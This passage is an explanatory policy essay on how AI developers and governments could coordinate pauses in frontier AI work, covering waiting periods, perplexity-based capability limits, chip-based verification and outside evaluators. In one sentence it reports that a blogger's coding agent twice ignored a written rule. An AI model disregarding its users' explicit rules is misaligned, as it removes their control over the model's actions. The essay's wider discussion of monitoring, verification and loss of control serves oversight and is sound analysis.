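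Governments have used conditional promises in treaties. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia won European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization before ratifying. The protocol took effect in 2005, more than seven years after countries adopted it.

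AI developers could also weight participants by size, since a large laboratory would not be reassured if only three small ones stopped. They would have to agree much faster than the Kyoto countries did, and a contract between them would carry the same antitrust risks as any coordinated pause.

### Waiting periods

A law can remove the advantage of staying out of a pause, at least within one country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants Congress to limit recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build better ones. Under his proposal, which Lifland quotes, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

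If every developer had to wait the same number of days before using its newest model for research on more capable ones, their relative positions would change little. They could still sell the model during the wait. Stopping then would also disrupt a developer less than stopping later, because its research would not yet depend on the new model.

Lifland estimates that the waiting period would cause a delay of about two months for an AI that could fully automate AI research, and three and a half to five months for one that could do nearly all white-collar work. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. He also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. He supports a waiting period but wants a longer one.

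Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, exempting safety work. In Lifland's model, keeping to it while AI takes over AI research would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. That is far more than the two or three days gained from the six-week postponement, because the wait repeats with each new frontier model.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check that it follows its rule. The blog Tech Trenches objects that the company also decides for itself which work counts as safety research. One of the blogger's own coding agents twice ignored a written rule in capital letters. A company is more accountable than a coding agent, but a researcher with a deadline could honestly describe a lot of useful capability work as safety work.

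### Shared capability limits

Developers could instead agree on a level of capability that nobody passes until safety methods have caught up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes using perplexity to measure that level. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, its score for that token is −log p. The average score over many tokens is the log-perplexity, and a lower average means better prediction.

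GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a perplexity measure and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent, and GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent. OpenAI saw striking new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and a model began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

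He wants developers to commit to a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they reached a definite milestone in monitoring. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no initial limit or date.

A limit on perplexity alone would miss much of AI progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the improvement between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that improvement.

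Laboratories also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, which rivals can't use. An independent evaluator could make the scores more comparable by testing every developer's models on the same secret texts and scoring them per character instead of per token. The evaluator would still have to set other limits for what models learn after pretraining.

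A shared limit would set back the leading developer most, because it would reach the limit first and have to wait. The wait might be short, since the gap between the top two developers on Epoch's index in September was only about seven weeks. OpenAI has already accepted a small part of this disadvantage by publishing scores that show competitors how far it has got.

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted shared limits as company policy. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to themselves. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with its ability to monitor the model.

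They wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their argument that shared standards are needed so that more cautious developers don't fall behind.

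UA.News notes that Altman and Brockman didn't explain what would happen to a developer that broke the limits, or what part governments would play. Without a penalty, a developer in the four-party example could still get 12 by continuing while the others stopped, so the proposal would be enough only if developers are in an assurance game.

### Proof that rivals have stopped

All of these arrangements fail if a developer can secretly carry on. Verification limits the damage from cheating even when it can't prevent cheating. Suppose one developer has stopped completely while a rival secretly continues at the usual pace of 15 index points a year. If inspectors visit every month, the rival gains little more than 1 point before they catch it, whereas without inspections it might gain 15 in a year.

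Frontier training needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few dozen advanced factories can make. Inspectors can therefore check the hardware without relying on the developer's word. They would first trace the chips through sales records, then count them in the data centres and install monitoring equipment. They could then confirm that the chips were switched off or doing only permitted work.

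Barnett and colleagues graded how ready the technology was in 2025 for 35 measures that could support a halt. They judged that 15 faced no technological hurdles, 12 needed significant effort, and eight lacked working prototypes.

| Measure | What it would show or control | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | Where the chips went | High |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether they are still there | High |
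| Controls on a whole data centre | Whether chips are on, and how closely they can work together | High |
| Location tracking built into chips | Whether a chip has moved | Low |
| Controls built into chips | What kind of work a chip may do | Low |
| Monitoring by software | Which programs are running | Low |

Governments could verify a complete shutdown sooner than a partial one, in which the developer stops training models but keeps serving customers. A data centre that uses almost no electricity isn't training anything. Showing that a busy data centre is only answering customers' questions is much harder, especially because reinforcement learning also has the model produce huge amounts of text. But a partial stop is much cheaper, since the developer keeps its revenue. Better chip controls would help mainly by letting governments verify a partial stop.

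Location tracking may have improved since 2025. In December of that year, Reuters reported that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had built optional software that could confirm which country a chip was in. Optional software is little use against an owner who wants to cheat, but it suggests that the technology is within reach.

One alternative is to stop making new AI chips. Barnett and colleagues think rival states could easily verify this, since they would only have to watch a few expensive, fragile factories. Existing chips would keep working, so customers would keep the services they have. But the chip industry would lose most of its growth, and developers could keep improving their training methods on their existing hardware.

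Verification is also intrusive. Inspectors might learn trade or military secrets, and the team concedes that its measures would greatly expand international authority over AI development. It presented the work at a workshop and calls its ideas preliminary. It doesn't estimate the cost of building the system, but the amount to verify is growing. In 2025 the team cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would increase tenfold in two years.

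### Taking the blame off one person

In an earlier example, fear of embarrassment over a needless stop raised a developer's threshold for stopping from 20 to 33 per cent. If someone else took half the blame, the threshold would fall to 27 per cent. A developer could share the blame by setting the conditions for a stop in advance or by letting outsiders call for one.

Medical researchers use both methods. In May 2002 an outside board recommended that an American trial of hormone treatment, with some 16,600 women taking part, end about three years early. Breast cancer cases had crossed a limit the researchers had set beforehand, and a broader index of harms and benefits also pointed to harm. The trial's sponsor stopped the treatment in July. No individual researcher had to take responsibility for abandoning an expensive study, and the board had no stake in finishing it.

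AI evaluators have a harder job because they have to interpret a model's behaviour instead of counting illnesses. They also have less power than other supervisors. UA.News reports that Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but American bank regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. thezvi supports audits and outside testing but worries that they lack enforcement power. A developer could give its evaluators some power by agreeing either to stop at their request or to publish its reasons for refusing within a day.

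A fully automatic rule puts the least blame on any one person, since nobody chooses to stop, and it acts fastest. But it can respond only to what its designers thought to measure. A rule based on perplexity, for example, would not have detected the arrival of reasoning models. An automatic rule can also do harm, as when China's stock market circuit breaker made some of the selling worse. Altman and Brockman accept that people will have to interpret any shared standard.

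Amodei would block models that pass certain capability levels without matching safeguards, which requires somebody to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about this, so he would rather limit the computing power that developers spend on AI research. Computing power is much easier to measure, but a fixed limit restricts safe and dangerous research alike, and better methods let developers do more with the same amount.

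After an incident, an automatic rule could first halt an agent for an hour or a training run for a day, short enough that a false alarm would cause little disruption. Evaluators would then decide whether to extend the stop. If the stop ended automatically unless they renewed it, developers would have less reason to fear that a brief pause would become permanent. But the evaluators would need enough time to finish their work, or a dangerous model might restart because they missed a deadline.

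### Would a freeze protect the leading companies?

Smaller developers object that an industry-wide slowdown would keep them behind. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he predicts that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins will dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers. The AI company Perplexity is sceptical of any company that asks for regulation protecting its own position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, says locked-out rivals must sell themselves to a market leader or close.

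These companies have an interest in the argument, but it is right about a freeze that stops everyone at their current level. Under a shared capability limit, the leaders would instead wait at the limit while Bellamy's institute used the next six months to reach it. A waiting period would also burden the leaders most, since they have the models most capable of speeding up their research.

The small companies would still be poorer and less well known. The leaders could sign long contracts with customers while their rivals caught up. Strict testing rules would also cost start-ups more relative to their size, though a law could exempt developers below a certain level of computing power. The form of the stop therefore matters a great deal, and the leaders shouldn't design it alone.

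### What if China carries on?

In his first essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that an agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not be "militarily existential". President Trump argues that only China is happy about talk of a slowdown. According to WKAR, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can be sure of keeping control.

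A waiting period that bound only American companies would delay them by three and a half to five months, if Lifland's estimate is right. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the delay would use up between about 30 and 80 per cent of it. American legislators might reasonably accept losing 30 per cent of the lead, but losing 80 per cent would leave very little room for error.

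thezvi thinks the United States can afford more caution than this suggests, because it has other ways of restraining China and because China might struggle to push far beyond the American frontier. Lifland believes that making AI safe will take many years, much longer than any lead could last, so he considers an international agreement essential. He would pause research first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. His plan is risky if China treats the pause as an opportunity, though an early pause costs less than one made when the most dangerous systems are months away.

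### Who controls the regulator?

A government that can easily stop a model might do so to punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says Amodei writes for pages about making AI behave but doesn't discuss the officials who would have the power to stop it.

The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes Amodei's June proposal to let the government block a model only because of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asked for safeguards against political favouritism. In November he added that officials should follow a well-defined procedure, so that their decisions would not be arbitrary or secret. The order against Fable 5 would not have met that standard, because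 it gave no details of the government's concern.

Lifland expects many problems with such a power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. A law could discourage officials from misusing it by making the government compensate a developer and its customers if a court found an order unjustified. Companies would then also lose less by obeying promptly.
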